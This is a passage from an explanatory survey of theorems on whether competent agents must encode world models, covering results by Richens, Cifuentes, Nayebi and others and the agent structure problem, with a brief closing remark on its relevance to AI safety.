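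The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to the given depth, but the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, so competence at those is enough. These goals are still unusual, since few people would train an agent to bet on how often something will happen, such as a robot slipping.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for goals that all concern the next state, an observer can't use its policy to put any limit on an individual transition probability. This is easiest to see in an environment where every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choice is consistent with every value of that probability.

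They conclude that no procedure can even partly determine the probabilities. This is true of the individual numbers, but an observer can still use the policy to compare some of them. If an optimal robot at office 2 has the goal of being at office 3 next and chooses "up" over "down", "up" must be at least as likely to get it there. The observer can't tell whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.2 and 0.1.

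### An experiment with less competent agents

Real agents may handle most goals well and fail completely at a few. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, because its δ describes the worst case. Richens and colleagues tested agents of this kind in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. They then used a simplified version of their method to estimate the environment from each agent's policy.

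Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the estimates was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. Competence on average was therefore enough to keep this error low in this environment, though the environment was small and artificial.

### What it means to contain a model

In the theorem, an agent "contains" a world model if an observer can compute one from its policy. The observer uses the same method for every agent and every environment that meets the assumptions, so the probabilities the method returns must come from the policy.

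A lookup table for the same policy contains the model too. Suppose an engineer writes down the slippery-floor robot's first action for every r. The entries change from "down" to "up" at 7, so a reader can work out that P is about 0.7. But 0.7 appears nowhere in the table, and a robot that follows the table never calculates it. Similarly, an astronomer could work out the length of the lunar month from a printed tide table, but nobody would say that the tide table predicts the moon's movements.

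The difference matters when the world changes as well as when an engineer moves the goal. If somebody dries the floor, a planning program needs only one new probability, but the table needs a new entry wherever the old probability affected the old one.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. The theorem supports this if it means that no training method can produce such a policy without the information about the environment getting into it. It doesn't show that the agent has a separate part that an engineer could find and inspect, so Brooks could accept the theorem and still reject explicit representations.

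Like Block's conversation machine, a table covering all the goals in the theorem would be far too large to build in any realistic environment. That makes a stored model more plausible, and so do the signs of look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks. But both pieces of evidence come from outside the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't show what an agent wants. Richens and colleagues recover a model of the environment from the agent's policy and its goals, so the observer has to know the goals already. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the goal from a policy and a model of the environment.

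The observer also has to know that the agent is competent in the real environment. If the agent is competent only by the standard of its own beliefs, the same method returns what it believes about the environment, which may be false. Those beliefs would still be useful for predicting what the agent will do.

Even a perfect set of transition probabilities leaves out some causal knowledge. Suppose the light in an office is on exactly when the robot is there. The probabilities don't show whether the robot's arrival turns on the light or the light brings the robot. An agent can achieve its goals without knowing which, as long as the two always go together. But if it has to cope with somebody rewiring the lights, it needs to know which one causes the other.

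### Agents that choose at random

Cifuentes proves that even an agent that tosses coins must learn about its environment, provided δ is below a half. The method needs this limit because an agent that bets by tossing a fair coin always has at least half the best possible chance of winning, and its bets reveal nothing about the environment. For a hundred tries with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, allowing coin tosses raises the bound on the error from 0.053 to about 0.079.

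Cifuentes also finds simpler questions for agents that don't choose at random. The observer can offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. With P = 0.7, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.343, of a single failure 0.3, and of four successes in a row 0.24. An optimal agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that P is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

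The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals still refer to the true states, and there is no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has made enough tries. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. Only the opening bet requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the true states.

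### What an agent must remember

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids this difficulty by testing agents with bets about their future observations. The results require only a limit on average regret, so an agent may do badly on some bets and may choose at random.

The main step is a formula for a single bet. Let m be the distance between the chance of winning and a half, and let w be the probability that the agent chooses the worse side. Its regret, as a share of the best possible chance of winning, is

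δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better side wins 80 per cent of the time, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 chooses the wrong side only 4 per cent of the time. If the better side wins 51 per cent of the time, an agent that always chooses the wrong side has a regret of only about 0.04. Low regret therefore shows that an agent distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones, but not that it can tell which of two nearly equal chances is better.

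When the agent sees the full state, Nayebi uses either-or goals like those for the slippery floor, and low average regret means low average error in the recovered probabilities. When the state is hidden, simple bets are not enough to recover the probabilities. Suppose a machine will show either 0 forever or 1 forever, and 0 is more likely. The best bets are the same whether the chance of 0 is 0.6 or 0.9, so we can't work out that chance from even a perfect agent's bets.

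Nayebi solves this by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the bet to a 70 per cent lottery but not to an 80 per cent one reveals that the event's chance is between the two. If the observer uses K lotteries spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent's average regret is δ̄, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the bound is 0.0225, or a typical error of about 0.15.

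The theorem on memory comes closest to a claim about what is inside the agent. Suppose two corridor robots sense only the ends. One has just stepped down from the upper end to office 3, and the other has just stepped up from the lower end to office 1. Both now read "in between". Each must bet on whether its next reading will be "upper end" if it goes up. The first should bet yes and the second no. If their memories are in the same state, they must bet the same way, or with the same probabilities, and on average they win half as often as they could.

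In general, suppose that a share q of the test cases pair two histories that the agent's memory merges, although they require opposite bets, each with a chance of at least ½ + γ of winning. The average regret over the pairs is then at least

½ q × 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

If q is a fifth and the right bets win 90 per cent of the time, this comes to about 0.089. An agent with lower regret can't have that memory and must distinguish more of those histories.

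Nayebi's theorem improves on Myhill and Nerode's, which groups histories that a given policy treats alike, whether or not it should. Nayebi's theorem identifies histories that any successful policy must treat differently, so it links the agent's memory to the world without anyone having to know the policy in detail. It also rules out the constant policies that made the good regulator theorem weak, as long as the tests include confident bets on both sides.

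The theorem doesn't determine what form the memory takes. An agent could keep a running estimate of where it is, or store every reading it has had and look up the answer. Nayebi proves that the memories of two agents with vanishing regret must match, apart from the names of their states, but only if neither remembers anything the tests don't require. A trained network may remember much more.

Some of Nayebi's labels also suggest more than the mathematics provides. If the tests come in separate groups, the memory must preserve the distinctions that matter in each group, which the paper calls "informational modularity". One number could encode all these distinctions, so the agent needn't have separate modules. An agent that faces changing conditions must also track which conditions apply. Nayebi compares this to emotion, while making no claim about feelings. In the corridor, one bit recording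 whether the floor is wet would be enough.

### Narrower agents

Most agents can't pursue every goal, and two other 2026 papers examine how much information about the world a narrower agent's policy contains. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study an agent with a single reward function that depends only on the state. An observer knows the reward function and that the policy is optimal, but initially knows nothing about the environment. With k states and m actions, learning the policy gives the observer exactly k log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

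The number doesn't depend on the reward, as long as some states have a higher reward than others. Before the observer knows anything about the environment, the names of the actions are interchangeable, so each of the mᵏ policies is equally likely to be the best one, and exact ties have probability zero. Finding out which policy is best is therefore like learning the result of a fair draw among them.

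For a robot with five offices and three actions, the policy gives 5 log₂ 3 ≈ 7.9 bits of information about the environment. That rules out all but 1/243 of the possible environments. But describing an environment takes 60 independent probabilities, four for each of the 15 combinations of office and action, so nearly everything about it remains unknown. Writing down the robot's table takes the same number of bits. An observer who already knew how the corridor worked would learn nothing about it from the policy.

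Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent holds this information. Their result covers only optimal policies that have no memory and involve no chance, and they leave policies that are good but not optimal to later work.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) consider agents that are competent only with the actions available to them. For example, a robot hand's command to pick up a block works only when the hand is close enough to reach it. They prove that if an agent does well at long tasks made up of usable actions, an observer can recover a model of what those actions do, even if the agent fails at a small share of the tasks. For tasks of depth 100, a permitted shortfall of 0.1 and failure on at most 1 per cent of tasks, the chance that the model's error exceeds about 0.105 is less than 1 in 2,000.

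In their experiment, a language model predicted the results of a simulated robot arm's actions, and a search used the predictions to find a way of moving three blocks together. The search finished the task in five steps on average when it considered only usable actions, but found no solution within its limit of four simulations when it considered every action. This shows that partial models help with planning, but it doesn't show that competent agents contain them, because Khetarpal and colleagues gave the search its model.

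### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent structure?

The theorems above recover information about the world from a policy, and in one case put limits on memory. They don't show that an agent plans or represents what it values. The hope that competent behaviour implies all of this is called the agent structure problem. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

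In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. A giant lookup table seems to be a counterexample, because it can copy any agent's behaviour for a limited time. Garrabrant replied that it may not be one, because the only way to find a table that behaves like an agent might be to use an agent. The claim would then be that there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its history, or in whatever process brought it to someone's attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table, since someone still has to pick out a good one.

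This makes the claim more plausible but less informative. A digger wasp repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, and evolution could count as the agent that found the routine. But counting evolution as the agent doesn't help predict whether the wasp will cope with a new situation. The claim also becomes empty if "agent-like behaviour" means whatever only agent-like architecture can produce.

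In his 2022 version of the problem, John Wentworth presented it as a possible selection theorem, which is a theorem about the internal structure that survives when a process such as training or evolution selects systems for their performance. He focused on systems that steer distant parts of the world, and offered a bounty for progress.

Alex Altair and six colleagues then tried to state the problem precisely. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) proposes that agent structure has three parts: a model of the world that changes with new observations, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and a representation of values that ranks those results. The sketch runs every program in one class through every environment in another, and keeps only the programs that perform well and have short descriptions.

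The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables. The corridor robot has three possible readings, so a table needs 88,572 entries to cover every sequence of up to ten readings. The two-state machine needs only six entries, which work for sequences of any length.

That example also shows why the two filters aren't enough on their own. The two-state machine is short and performs perfectly, but it has no model of the corridor and doesn't plan. Altair therefore wants environments varied enough that no simple trick works in all of them. The wall-following rule for mazes would pass if every environment were a maze with connected walls.

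The desired theorem would provide a function f that puts a minimum on the amount of agent structure:

structure(program) ≥ f(t, ε, ℓ)

This would hold for every program that, after t steps, is within ε of ideal performance and has a description no longer than ℓ. The minimum should approach full agent structure as t grows and ε and ℓ shrink. But ℓ must stay large enough to allow a real agent, because no ten-line program can do well everywhere. The inequality also holds if f is always zero, so how much the theorem tells us would depend on how quickly f rises.

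Nobody can prove or disprove this yet, because the sketch doesn't define "structure" or specify the two classes. Altair's team also considered other possible results, including that only an agent performs best and that no general method can decide how much agent structure a program has.

A limit on length may also select the wrong programs, because it favours short ones that try every possibility, however long that takes, while real systems have to act in time. As with the mail sorter, an engineer with a deadline may do better to work out the answers in advance and install a simple rule. A filter that ignores running time could therefore favour agent structure in cases where training under realistic limits would not produce it.

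Since 2024, researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. Harwood's generalisation of the good regulator theorem describes good behaviour more exactly, and Harwood and colleagues present their later result as a contribution to the part about world models. Nayebi's memory theorem comes closest to a conclusion about what is inside the agent. No theorem yet shows that an agent that performs well must have a planning part or a representation of values. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, a list of writing on the question, also includes a March 2026 essay that likens language models to giant lookup tables of shallow circuits, so the lookup table is still a possibility in the debate.

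Dovetail argues that an answer either way would help with AI safety. If the conjecture is true, a system's performance in training would set a minimum for how agent-like it is. If it is false, some systems could perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous. That doesn't follow for environments where the systems perform well, because they could do the same harm there as an agent with the same policy. In new environments, a system without a planner might fail where an agent would keep pursuing its goal, but that failure could also be dangerous.
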